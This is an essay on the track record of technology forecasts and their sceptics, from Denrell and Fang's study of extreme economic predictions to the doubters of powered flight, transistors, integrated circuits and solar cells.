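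For the field data, Denrell and Fang used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 in *The Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists. They defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They then checked whether the economists who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes were also the most accurate overall. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes a description of the method.

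Forecasters who made more correct extreme calls were less accurate on average. The analyst with six correct extreme calls, the most of anyone, had the worst overall record, missing the actual figures by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. The economists whose predictions stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate.

Denrell also gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who made the most accurate forecast in the last period. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The example is weak evidence because Denrell picked Sohn for winning the last period, and the winner of a single period will usually have done worse in others, whatever their skill.

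*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show the effect without depending on any real economist. The simulation generated 10,000 partly predictable random outcomes, centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast, a large and deliberate error.

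| Average squared error (lower is better) | Perfect forecaster | Extremist |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.67 | 6.96 |
| Largest 5% of outcomes only | 2.12 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error was about ten times the sensible forecaster's over all outcomes, but the extremist was more accurate on the largest ones. A sensible forecaster rarely has enough evidence to predict something extraordinary, so the forecast is too low when it happens. The extremist's forecast is too high in those cases, but by slightly less.

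Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what people forecast, not by what happened. For technologies, this would mean collecting everything experts called hopeless and finding out what became of it.

### How much of this carries over to technology?

The field study used only three years of data. An unsigned review on Daily Speculations, a website for investors, called that very little and wondered whether the researchers had chosen the period selectively. The reviewer offered no evidence of selective choice, but the complaint about length is fair because economic surprises affect every forecaster at once. A single burst of inflation could account for several of one analyst's six correct calls.

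The reviewer also disliked the measure of success. Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's share of successful extreme forecasts and their average error, and the reviewer thought that some link was bound to arise by chance. The objection has some merit. As the reviewer quotes the definition, a forecast counted as a success if both it and the outcome were more than 20% away from the average prediction. An economist who forecast a figure 80% above the average would therefore get credit when the outcome was 21% above it, even though the forecast added a large error to their record. However, the objection doesn't affect the model or the simulation, and it partly restates the original point that people who make many extreme forecasts collect both hits and errors.

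The study also used a fairly mild definition of "extreme". If economists expected 2% inflation on average, anything above 2.4% counted. The first powered flight was a much rarer event. The effect should be stronger for rarer events, since bold forecasts of them are harder to justify, but the study cannot show how much stronger.

A forecast can also be right about an event but wrong about its timing. Rudolf Hauser, writing on Daily Speculations, imagined someone who had predicted the financial collapse of 2008 for sound reasons but expected it too early. Scored quarterly, that person would have been wrong for years, although anyone who listened would have avoided the crash. Technology forecasts often have the same problem. An engineer who understands exactly why a machine will work may still get the date wrong by ten years, and if the hit rate includes dates, that forecast will count as a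 miss, just as a wrong guess would.

Economists also forecast the same few quantities repeatedly, which gives each of them a record. Most people who judge a new technology do so only once or twice in public, so there may be no record to compare with a famous success. Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. That conclusion applies better to inflation forecasts than to engineering. He distinguishes fields where luck matters a great deal, such as trading and start-ups, from those that demand a definite skill, such as sprinting. Technology involves both, since an expert can calculate from physics whether a wing will lift a given weight, but whether people will buy the aeroplane depends on much that nobody knows.

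When there is no record to check, we can still examine the reasons given for a prediction. FT Alphaville did this with Nouriel Roubini, the economist who became famous for predicting the financial crisis. It admired the arguments in a speech he gave in 2006 and thought they would have been illuminating even if he had been wrong about the severity of the recession. We can judge old sceptics the same way. A reader in 1926 could have found the flaw in Bickerton's argument against a Moon rocket without waiting for one to reach the Moon in 1959.

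Denrell thinks the people who expected Elvis Presley and the Beatles to fail were probably being sensible, given the data they had, and that others dug up their predictions only after the musicians had succeeded. Anyone who predicted that either would outsell every other artist would have been right without good reason. A sceptic who gave the aeroplane little chance could also have been sensible. But some sceptics may have overlooked evidence that was already in print, and only the details of each case can show which ones did.

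## What did the doubters of flight get right and wrong?

Simon Newcomb, whom people often quote as a mistaken sceptic, was an astronomer and one of the best-known American scientists of his time. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, argued roughly like this:

1. Wings moving through the air must hold up any machine that is heavier than air.
2. If an inventor doubles every dimension of such a machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold.
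3. The larger engine gives more than four times the power, but less than eight times.
4. Machines therefore fly worse as they get bigger. Animals seem to confirm this, since most fliers are insects, and the condor is said to struggle after a heavy meal.
5. The first successful flyer will therefore be the work of a watchmaker and will carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

He added that a machine able to carry one man would need "some new metal or some new force", but the Wrights flew two years later without either.

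### Where the argument fails

Step 2 is correct. The mistake is in step 4, where Newcomb treats the lift from each square foot of wing as fixed. In fact it depends on speed:

lift = wing area × speed² × a factor for the wing's shape, its angle and the density of the air

In level flight, lift equals weight. A machine doubled in every dimension has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. At the same angle, the machine must fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. The Wrights wrote in *The Century* in 1908 that their longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds against a twenty-mile-an-hour wind, which is about 30 miles an hour through the air. A copy with doubled dimensions would have needed to fly at about 42 miles an hour.

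Evidence from birds had been in print for decades. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported in 1869 that an Australian crane weighs 339 times as much as a sparrow and has only a seventh of the wing area for its weight. Cranes can fly even though these figures are almost exactly what Newcomb's law predicts for a sparrow enlarged seven times in each dimension, which would weigh 343 (7 × 7 × 7) times as much.

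In an essay of October 1903, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb recognised that at a certain speed a tilted plane can "bear any required weight". He estimated that a plane ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, and asked how the pilot would stop. That was a fair question about such a small wing. But the Wrights' machine had about five times the area, according to figures that the engineer Octave Chanute, a friend of the brothers, passed on in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. It could stay up at about 44 feet a second and, flying into the wind, it moved over the ground at only about ten miles an hour.

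### Power and weight

Newcomb had found a real difficulty in the extra power needed to fly faster. Power is drag multiplied by speed. If the doubled machine is as efficient as the original, it has eight times the drag and flies 1.41 times as fast, so it needs about 11.3 times the power. Newcomb estimated that its engine would supply less than eight times the original's power. For any type of engine, then, a given design has a maximum size at which it can fly.

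The Wrights had run into this problem as boys, when they built a series of toy helicopters and found that the larger ones flew worse. But the scaling law does not show whether the largest machine that can fly is the size of an insect or an airliner. To find out, Newcomb needed figures for real engines and wings, and he gave none.

Chanute (1904) gave engine weights in a paper read to American scientists two weeks after the Wrights' first flight. The steam engine on Henri Giffard's 1852 airship weighed 154 pounds per horsepower. The electric motor on the French war balloon *La France* weighed 130 pounds per horsepower in 1885, and by 1897 the French inventor Clément Ader had a steam engine that weighed about seven.

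The Wrights' machine weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot and had 12 horsepower, so each horsepower had to lift about 62 pounds. The motor from *La France* weighed about twice that much per horsepower, which would have left nothing for the wings or the pilot. Ader's engine would have left 55 pounds per horsepower for the rest of the machine and its pilot. Doubt about engines was therefore much more reasonable in 1885 than in 1901, when Newcomb's argument was already out of date.

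Light engines were not enough by themselves, as Chanute's figures for earlier machines show.

| Machine | Weight (pounds) | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiram Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 363 | 22 |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 40 | 27 |
| Wright brothers, 1903 | 750 | 12 | 62 |

The Wrights needed less than half as much power per pound. They had found that the published tables of air pressure were unreliable, so they measured nearly fifty wing surfaces themselves. They also worked out a theory of propellers, and their first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Samuel Langley had managed.

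The "new metal" also proved unnecessary. Newcomb had wanted a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. Its density would be about a third of steel's and close to aluminium's, but no metal that thin is stiff. The Wrights instead got stiffness from the structure, by placing one cloth-covered wing above another and bracing the pair with struts and wires. When their engine gave more power than expected, they used the surplus to carry 150 pounds of extra strengthening.

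The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could get around Newcomb's scaling law by changing the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said that his law covered only machines built on the same model. He then joked that enough humming-birds could carry a party of people if anyone could combine their forces, and went on to reject all other designs anyway.

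Balance was the other great obstacle. Chanute blamed poor stability for the failures of Maxim, Ader and Langley, and the Wrights wrote that almost every experimenter had failed to master it. Newcomb came close to identifying this problem when he wrote that a bird's muscles respond instantly to its brain, while a machine has neither muscles nor a brain. The Wrights addressed it by letting the pilot twist the wings and move a rudder, and they practised on gliders for three years before adding an engine.

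Newcomb could also have learned from Langley's experiments. In 1896, five years before the article about the watchmaker, Langley's steam-driven models made three flights of about three-quarters of a mile and landed safely each time. They carried no passenger, but they were far larger than anything a watchmaker would build.

### What Newcomb left open

Newcomb's doubt applied to existing materials and sources of power. In October 1903, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. The site could not find a source for the blunter line usually attributed to him, which calls flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

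In the 1906 book Newcomb weakened "quite likely" to "not impossible". The book also includes his strongest claim, that no practicable machine could fly long distances using known materials and forces. He thought he had proved this as thoroughly as anyone can prove a physical fact. By then Chanute's report of the Wrights' success had been in print for two years, and one of their 1905 flights had covered more than six miles, so Newcomb's mistake was harder to excuse than it had been in 1901. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his claim about long-distance flight against him after an aviator had flown between those cities.

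His reputation may also have delayed recognition of the Wrights. *They Wouldn't Believe*, a history of how people received news of the flights, cites his essay as one reason Americans dismissed reports that two bicycle mechanics had flown.

Newcomb was right about rain, however. Congress had recently funded an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called this absurd, but Newcomb defended them. He wrote that nobody would try to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite, and that bringing enough moist air to a dry field is a task of the same kind. He and the scientists were right, because explosions do not bring moist air from elsewhere. Both doubts appear in the 1901 article, but a collection of sceptics' mistakes would include only his doubt about flight.

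### The argument from past wonders

Newcomb wrote that if he called an airship impossible, critics would remind him of philosophers who had said the same about things that later happened. His reply, which he called the main point of the article, was that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference, at least when people have long sought a wonder and never found it.

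The reasoning Newcomb attacked was unsound, even though the people who used it were right about flight, because it can be used equally well to defend machines that cannot work. For example, *Historical Perspective*, an essay on a website about Bessler's wheel, a supposed eighteenth-century perpetual-motion machine, retells Newcomb's error at length.

His next argument was not much better. He argued that inventors rarely solve problems that people have worked on for centuries, and that progress comes from unexpected directions. He said that people in 1800 would have predicted a flying machine but not the telegraph. His main examples of unsolved problems were squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube. Mathematicians had proved that these were impossible under the traditional rules, but nobody had proved that flight was impossible.

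Newcomb had chosen his reference class by hand, just as his opponents had chosen theirs. To show that long-sought goals usually stay out of reach, he would have needed to include the ones people had reached, such as finding longitude at sea. That problem had also defeated people for centuries before clockmakers and astronomers solved it in the eighteenth century, partly by a method proposed more than 200 years earlier.

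### Kelvin, Melville and *The New York Times*

Lists of bad predictions often quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible". Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* labels this a misquotation, with no known source for that wording. But MacTutor, a university's history of mathematics site, presents it as a genuine remark from 1895.

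Kelvin certainly wrote a short letter to Baden Baden-Powell on 8 December 1896, declining to join the Aeronautical Society. Baden-Powell was trying to revive the society. Its membership had fallen to three, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*. Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, and that he expected no good results from the trials then under way.

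Lacking faith in flight is different from claiming it is impossible, and the part about current trials was quite a good forecast. Lilienthal had died four months earlier, and the Wrights had not yet begun. Ader's machine failed in 1897, and Langley's full-sized machine failed in 1903.

Kelvin later went further, saying in a newspaper interview of April 1902 that no balloon and no aeroplane would "ever be practically successful". He was wrong about both. Collier, who reads out the interview in the video *physicists don't know how planes work*, points out that by then people had been promising flight for fifty years, and thinks most of us would have been sceptical too.

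Kelvin was not hostile to new technology in general. In the week of the interview, The Spectator (1902) reported that he expected wireless telegraphy across the oceans to succeed soon, and it did.

Rear Admiral George Melville, an expert on engines, was the US Navy's chief engineer for sixteen years. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rear Admiral George Wallace Melville* (1948) credits him with guiding work on the machinery of more than 150 ships. In 1901 he wrote that no field had received "so much inventive seed" with so little return as the attempt to fly. He added, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012), that people were no nearer to a commercial solution than in ancient times.

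This was a fair description of the commercial record. But according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Melville also saw no basis for hoping to use airships or aeroplanes in commerce or war, and both were in military use by 1914. His position therefore gave him little insight here, although he was right that the enthusiasts of 1901 had no working machine.

The *New York Times* editorial of October 1903, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, was mostly a joke at Langley's expense. It supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Since machines, unlike birds, cannot improve by trying, it argued, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years". Those figures are the two made-up figures for birds, multiplied by a thousand.

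The editorial also contained a better argument, that workshops could not build a machine as exactly as mathematicians had calculated it, and that a flying machine might not tolerate the errors. Langley's attempt did end in the river. According to a comment on Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, his machine barely flew even after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later. Chanute, however, thought the launching gear was at fault.

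The War Department was more careful in its final report on Langley's project, quoted by Great Aviation Quotes. It predicted that a practical machine "on these lines" would still take years of expert work and thousands of dollars. This sceptical forecast about timing came true. Even the Wrights, who had a much better design, needed until the autumn of 1905 to solve their remaining problems of balance.

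### The optimists who failed

Chanute names three celebrated inventors who had built full-sized powered machines before the Wrights. Maxim spent about $100,000 on a machine that tore up its guide rail in 1894 and broke as it dropped to the ground. Ader spent a similar sum from the French War Department, which then refused him more. Langley's machine failed twice, in October and December 1903. A sceptic who predicted that each machine would not fly would have been right about these three and wrong about the Wrights'.

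Others lost their lives. Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides in Germany before a gust killed him in 1896, and Percy Pilcher died in 1899 when his glider broke. Friedrich Wölfert and his engineer died in 1897 after a petrol motor set fire to their airship. Experts who are now rarely quoted had warned against putting petrol motors near the gas, and Chanute wrote that such accidents had confirmed their fears.

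Chanute's earlier book, *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), describes many more attempts, most of them failures. He compiled it nine years before anyone succeeded, so he could not have chosen the attempts with the outcome in mind. This makes it a better sampling frame than a modern list of pioneers, although it leaves out inventors whose work never reached print.

Not all these people were simply mistaken. Maxim's failure counted against the forecast that his machine would fly, but not against the forecast that people would fly. In 1889 Lilienthal had hoped only that research would bring nearer the day when someone rose on wings, "if only for a few seconds". The Wrights' first flight lasted twelve seconds. They had studied Lilienthal's and Langley's work and Chanute's book, and wrote that this reading spared them many hopeless efforts. The novelist H. G. Wells expected a successful aeroplane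 "very probably before 1950", and the Wrights flew one in 1903.

Other optimistic claims about flight have largely been forgotten. *Sure it does…*, from History's Newsstand, reproduces an 1898 American magazine article, "A New Flying Machine That Flies", about a folding machine with propellers. The inventor kept many details secret, and there is no sign that the machine ever left the ground.

### Doubts about usefulness

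Once aeroplanes were flying, people argued about what they could be used for. Chanute was an optimist about flight and one of the first to praise the Wrights in public, but in the same paper he said that aeroplanes were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He based this on Newcomb's law, which held that an aeroplane's weight would grow as the cube of its length but its wing area only as the square, so he expected aeroplanes to stay small and carry few passengers. He accepted that greater speed would help, but not enough.

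He underestimated how much speed would rise. The Wrights' wings carried about 1.5 pounds per square foot at 30 miles an hour. At ten times the speed, with the same wing angle and air density, each square foot could carry 100 times as much, or 150 pounds. A regular passenger service opened in Florida in 1914. By 1960, Collier notes, more Americans travelled by plane than by train.

Newcomb returned to the subject in September 1908. *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a summary in the New Zealand newspaper *The Dominion*, shows that he now accepted that people could fly, but denied that flight would matter much in commerce or war. He had raised some of these doubts in 1901, so he had not invented them to save face. He argued that an aeroplane could not carry much without unmanageable wings, and that it could not stop in mid-air for repairs. He also argued that an airship would need to be at least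 half a mile long to compete with ocean steamers.

He was wrong about the aeroplane's carrying capacity but right that airships would not replace cargo ships. The *Hindenburg*, among the largest airships ever built, was only about 800 feet long. He was also right that it would be very hard to hit a target with a bomb from two miles up, but air forces bombed cities anyway.

George Sutherland made a simpler objection in a 1901 book of forecasts, quoted in *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011). He argued that holding goods up in the air takes far more power than moving them along the ground, so a trader would be foolish to send them by air. Chanute's figures support the claim about power. A locomotive could haul about 4,000 pounds per horsepower on level track, while flying models lifted 30 to 55. Ships and trains still carry most heavy freight for this reason. But Sutherland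 did not allow for passengers and mail, where people will pay a great deal to save time.

The best-known doubt about aeroplanes from 1908 appeared in *The Manchester Guardian*, whose writer could not understand "to what practical use" anyone could put a heavier-than-air machine. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* traced the quotation to a comparison of aeroplanes with airships, published a week after the Wrights' public success. Airships could hover, carry more people and cruise at 650 feet, whereas the Wrights had reached only about 20 feet, where they were an easy target. The writer praised European governments for concentrating on airships. Six years later, armies were using aeroplanes for reconnaissance.

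Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, uses "beta bias" to describe the mistake of comparing an early version of a new technology with a mature rival and forgetting that the new one will improve. The idea is sensible, but the comparison of early aeroplanes with airships doesn't fit it well because, as a reader commented under the essay, the airship was not mature in 1908 either. A Zeppelin crashed that year and nearly ruined its maker, and accidents had destroyed twelve of the nineteen built by 1913. The reader added that airships were still better for long commercial flights until the late 1930s.

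Airship enthusiasts also expected their machines to improve. In 1902 the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont predicted one that would carry 1,000 passengers from New York to Le Havre in two days, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *Santos Dumont's Prophecy* (1902). No airship ever did this. Someone in 1908 who allowed generously for improvement would therefore have had reason to back both airships and aeroplanes.

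To choose between airships and flying machines, an investor needed evidence about how much each could improve. Chanute had some in December 1903. In Paris that April, he had found French experimenters turning from airships to gliders. They thought airships had nearly reached their top speed for the time being, and Chanute expected the flying machine to become "very much faster".

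## How long were the doubters of transistors and solar cells right?

Several doubts about transistors and solar cells held up for decades, whereas Newcomb's forecast that the first flying machine would carry "nothing heavier than an insect" was disproved after two years. People doubted that the devices would be cheap enough, good enough or ready soon. Hardly anyone called either one impossible, because Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had working examples to show when it announced them.

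### How people greeted the transistor

A transistor amplifies an electric current or switches it on and off. Vacuum tubes did that job in the radios and electronic computers of the 1940s. Bell announced the transistor in 1948, and few outright sceptics left any record. That September, *Popular Science* called it a device that "may start a revolution in electronics", in a passage quoted by the amateur-radio blog KB6NU (2010). The magazine thought cost would probably decide whether transistors replaced the tubes in home radios. *Transistor Boom Begins after Engineers Abandon Cat Whiskers* (1951), Scientific American's reprint of an extract from August 1951, was more confident, saying it seemed "certain that transistors will replace vacuum tubes in almost every application".

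The sceptic people usually quote is Lee de Forest, who invented the Audion, the first vacuum tube that could amplify. In *Popular Mechanics* in 1952 he praised the transistor's "amazing amplification power", but wrote that its limits on frequency and power "will never permit its general replacement of the Audion amplifier".

De Forest (1952) was much more optimistic about transistors in another article from the same year, *The Future of the Transistor*, than his *Popular Mechanics* line suggests. He expected them to replace tubes soon in all hearing aids and guided missiles. IBM had a calculator in New York whose 6,000 tubes filled a rack of about 150 square feet, and he estimated that transistors would need a fiftieth of that area. He also foresaw matchbox-sized radios and pocket televisions. He thought tubes would remain indispensable only "for certain purposes", especially in circuits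 that needed high voltages.

De Forest's doubts were true of some transistors of the time. In *The Amazing Transistor*, an editorial for a radio magazine, Reed (1952) reported that the new junction transistor gave its full gain only up to a few kilocycles (thousands of cycles a second), and that one of the more powerful units produced two watts. But Reed also reported that the older point-contact type, already in mass production, worked at up to 75 megacycles, far above De Forest's limit of "a few hundred kilocycles". Evidence against at least the frequency half of his "never" was therefore in print within the year.

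Reed's own editorial shows how easily a collector of bad predictions could make an enthusiast look like a sceptic. Reed thought the junction transistor might "revolutionize the entire electronics industry" and replace tubes completely in computers. But in his last paragraph, he called it "highly improbable" that the transistor would eventually replace the vacuum tube. He seems to have meant that it would not replace tubes everywhere, but readers could easily miss that if the sentence were quoted alone.

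Tube makers had their own reasons to expect tubes to survive. An article in Radio Age, the house magazine of the manufacturer RCA, promised that displaced tubes "will find new jobs in new electronic gear". Tubes were cheaper at first. De Forest heard that a transistor cost more than $10 to make in 1952. A modern note to Gernsback (1953), in *Transistor Transition*, puts the figure at about $8 the next year, or $95 in 2024 dollars. The same note mentions a "never-transistor crowd" who denied that transistors could ever replace tubes, but it names nobody. Hugo Gernsback, a magazine publisher, was not one of them. By June 1957, in *Transistor Growth*, he expected semiconductors to take over every use of the tube.

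Tubes lasted longer than he expected. According to the modern introduction to de Forest's article, it took until the 1980s for solid-state devices to replace nearly all of them, and even then television sets kept their picture tubes. De Forest also predicted in 1952 that people would cook with short radio waves, and most microwave ovens still generate those waves with a kind of vacuum tube.

De Forest describes one conversation in which he was the optimist. He advised Admiral Ellery Stone, the head of a cable company, to use transistors in the amplifiers of a planned transatlantic cable because they would last for ever. De Forest was amazed when Stone replied that nobody yet knew how long a transistor would last, but engineers at Bell confirmed this. The tubes in a recent cable to Havana had an expected life of 22 years, which mattered because repairing a cable meant sending a ship. The first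 transatlantic telephone cable, opened in 1956, used tubes, and no transatlantic cable used transistors until 1970. Stone's doubt was sensible for almost two decades, but lists of sceptics' predictions leave it out.

### Objections to the integrated circuit

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit, a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor. According to Linda Hall Library, he recalled being surprised at how much opposition it met. Only about half a dozen people saw its potential. Critics said that manufacturers could not mass-produce integrated circuits, and that the circuits would cost too much and work less well than separate components. Some electrical engineers also feared for their jobs.

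This is the closest thing to a crowd of sceptics in the transistor's history, but the account comes from the inventor's memory and doesn't name the critics. Their objections were still reasonable. If 90% of the transistors on a slice of silicon work, and faults occur independently, a circuit of 20 transistors works only 12% of the time (0.9^20), and a circuit of 100 almost never works. If manufacturers improve until 99.99% of transistors work, the circuit of 100 works 99% of the time. Whether the argument against bulk production is right therefore depends on how reliably the factory makes transistors.

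Doubts about cost were also right at first. History of Computer Communications attributes the slow start of integrated circuits to their high manufacturing cost. The Apollo Moon programme and the Minuteman missile programme, for which weight and reliability mattered more than price, bought them and helped to change manufacturers' minds.

Earlier doubters had declined to fund the integrated circuit. In 1949 Werner Jacobi of Siemens filed a patent for five transistors on one base, intended for a small, cheap hearing aid, but nothing commercial came of it. The British engineer Geoffrey Dummer proposed an integrated circuit in 1952. According to Hackaday's *How the Integrated Circuit Came to Be* (2017), the British armed forces could see no use for it and British industry would not invest. They missed a hugely important technology, though in 1952 nobody knew how to manufacture it.

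In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities*, Kilby (2000) said that people had done far more with the integrated circuit than anyone, himself included, had imagined in 1958. So at least one optimist underestimated it too. But inventors whose devices exceed all expectations are much more likely than other inventors to give Nobel lectures.

### The rivals that also had backers

Integrated circuits were one of several solutions to the problem of wiring thousands of separate parts together. According to Hackaday, the US Army backed Micro-Modules, small ceramic squares that each held one component and snapped together. The Navy had a similar scheme called Project Tinkertoy. Westinghouse tried to arrange materials at the molecular level to perform electronic functions. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, became obsessed with a switch called the four-layer diode, to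 which Computer History Museum's *The Integrated Circuit* attributes his company's downfall.

Each of these had a powerful sponsor or a famous champion, and each had sceptics who were right. Texas Instruments was working on Micro-Modules when Kilby joined, and he thought they didn't solve the real problem, because a complicated machine would still need just as many parts. Eight of Shockley's staff left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, partly because they wanted to make silicon transistors instead of four-layer diodes. One of them was Robert Noyce, who worked out how to manufacture integrated circuits. People remember Kilby and Noyce as optimists about integrated circuits and forget that they were also sceptical of technologies that failed.

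Later engineers hoped to overtake the silicon chip with something better.

| Device | What its backers hoped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cryotron, from the 1950s | Tiny superconducting switches would make computers small and frugal | They needed liquid helium to keep them cold, and silicon circuits overtook them in the 1960s |
| Bubble memory, from the late 1960s | Magnetic chips with no moving parts would replace disk drives | Disks and ordinary memory chips got cheaper too fast, and several makers left the business in the early 1980s |
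| Josephson-junction computers, from the 1960s | Superconducting logic would run much faster than silicon | IBM ended its main project in 1983 |
| Gallium arsenide logic, from the 1970s | Electrons move faster in it than in silicon, so computers would too | Seymour Cray designed a supercomputer around it, and his company went bankrupt in 1995 |

The doubters of these devices are hard to name. Engineers used to joke that gallium arsenide was the material of the future and always would be, but people usually repeat the joke without naming its author. Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, published his doubts in *What Makes a Good Computer Device?* (1985), an article in *Science*. He argued that transistors are hard to replace because they amplify strongly, which lets each stage of a computer restore a clean signal even though no two devices are exactly alike. Many proposed replacements could not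 do this. Keyes wrote partly with hindsight, since IBM had given up on Josephson junctions two years earlier.

The physics behind these projects was sound. Brian Josephson shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for predicting the effect that IBM was trying to use, and gallium arsenide is now common in lasers and in the radio circuits of mobile phones. But silicon kept improving while these devices caught up, and the forecast that they would beat it in computers was wrong. Neither four hand-picked failures nor the transistor's success can show how often new technologies succeed. But a fair judgement of the sceptics has to include those who doubted the cryotron as well as those who doubted the transistor.

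### The solar cell as a toy

The solar cell came out of Bell's transistor research. In its advertisement *Bell Telephone Laboratories Solar Battery* (1954), Bell Labs said that a square yard of cells would turn sunshine into 50 watts of electricity, at an efficiency of 6%. It described the invention as "still in the early experimental stage".

Others made bolder claims for the solar cell. Perlin writes in *Saved By the Space Race* that few of Bell's inventions had excited the press and the public so much. John Yellott, an engineer and solar energy expert, called the cell the first really important breakthrough in the field. *Newsweek* reported in 1955 that many people expected it to compete with atomic power one day.

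In June 1954, a writer in *Scientific American* mildly doubted the solar cell's prospects, thinking it "not likely to replace large-scale power plants" because a 30,000-kilowatt battery would have to cover some 100 acres. Musser, in *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, reprinted the whole item and found its predictions "charmingly dated". The estimate of the area was about right, since at 50 watts a square yard, 30,000 kilowatts would take 600,000 square yards, or 124 acres. But the writer was wrong to think that needing so much land would deter builders. Modern solar farms often use more than that for the same peak output, because their builders leave space between the rows.

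The magazine later exaggerated its own doubt by reprinting part of the item under the headline *Solar Cells Only Good for Rural Phone Systems*. The word "only" was not in the original, which mentioned rural telephones as one example of the small jobs Bell hoped the cell would do.

Daryl Chapin, one of the cell's three inventors, gave a harsher assessment. In 1956 a one-watt cell cost $286, and Chapin calculated that a homeowner would have to pay $1,430,000 for the 5,000 cells needed to power an average house. He concluded that solar cells, however exciting the prospect, clearly could not yet compete commercially. Companies ended up using them in toys and transistor radios.

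For a while officials and the press preferred a rival, the atomic battery, in which radioactive strontium powered a silicon cell. RCA's president used one to send the message "atoms for peace" in front of an audience. The *Illustrated London News* wrote that the invention might prove as far-reaching as Faraday's discovery of how to generate electricity. Perlin, a historian who also promotes solar energy, heard years later from a scientist on the project that RCA had closed the blinds for the demonstration. Daylight on the silicon would have generated far more electricity than the strontium did. By Perlin's account, Bell's solar cell outperformed the atomic battery by a factor of a million.

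Satellites gave the solar cell a market. Hans Ziegler, a power expert in the US Army, saw that a satellite's ordinary batteries would run down in two or three weeks, while solar cells could keep going. The satellite Vanguard I went into orbit with six solar cells in March 1958. Its chemical battery ran down within 19 days, but its solar-powered radio transmitted for six years. In 1958 the Soviet scientist Yevgeniy Fedorov correctly predicted that solar cells would become the main source of power in space. Chapin was also right that they could not power a house at a sensible price.

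### The goals of the 1970s

High oil prices in the 1970s made the US government much more interested in solar energy. In April 1978 the President's Council on Environmental Quality concluded that an all-out effort could supply a quarter of the country's energy from the sun by 2000 and "significantly more than half" by 2020, according to Science for the People's *Here Comes the Sun*. A review for President Carter by policy analysts from 30 federal agencies put the potential at 10% to 25%. *Toward a National Plan for the Accelerated Commercialization of Solar Energy* (Bennington, Bohannon and colleagues, 1980), a study for the Department of Energy, estimated 16% to 23% for 2000, depending on how much the government spent.

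These figures covered solar energy in a broad sense, and much of it was heat. In 2000 all renewable energy, including dams and firewood, supplied only about 6% of US energy. Denzer's *Solar Futures* lists the 1978 goals among solar predictions that look too wishful in retrospect. But the council had called them "optimistic but achievable" if the country committed the necessary resources, which it did not do. A conditional forecast is hard to call wrong when its condition is not met, but people who had planned on solar supplying a quarter of the nation's energy were still disappointed.

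The government also set goals for solar cells alone. The U.S. Senate's *Solar Photovoltaic Energy Research, Development and Demonstration Act of 1978* (1978) records a hearing on a bill for an accelerated programme. The resulting law aimed to double production every year for ten years, a 1,024-fold increase, to about 2,000 megawatts of cells a year. At the end of the ten years, the whole world was making well under 100 megawatts a year.

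### A sceptical study that was too optimistic

In 1977 the White House science office asked for an independent study of solar cells. The American Physical Society chose a panel of scientists who knew the relevant physics but had no large stake in the field. Noyce was on the committee that reviewed their work. Ehrenreich, who had chaired the panel, and Martin summarised the results in *Solar photovoltaic energy* in 1979.

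They reasoned from costs. To compete with coal in 2000, solar modules (panels of connected cells) would have to sell for 10 to 40 cents per watt in 1975 dollars, about a twentieth of the current price. The Department of Energy wanted 50 cents by 1986. The panel went through the manufacture of a silicon module step by step:

| Step | Projected cost per watt |
|---|---|
| Growing a single crystal of silicon | 10 cents |
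| Sawing it into thin wafers | 12 cents |
| Turning the wafers into cells | 13 cents |
| Connecting and mounting the cells | 18 cents |
| Whole module, including the purified silicon | 62 cents |

The panel considered even this projection optimistic and hard to beat without major technical advances. It judged solar cells "unlikely to exceed 1%" of US electricity production in 2000. Reaching 1% would mean making 2,000 megawatts of cells a year for a decade, more than 1,000 times the rate at the time, and spending about $20 billion. The panel expected solar cells to take "some 30 years or more" to become a mature source of power, because the shifts from wood to coal and from coal to oil had been slow.

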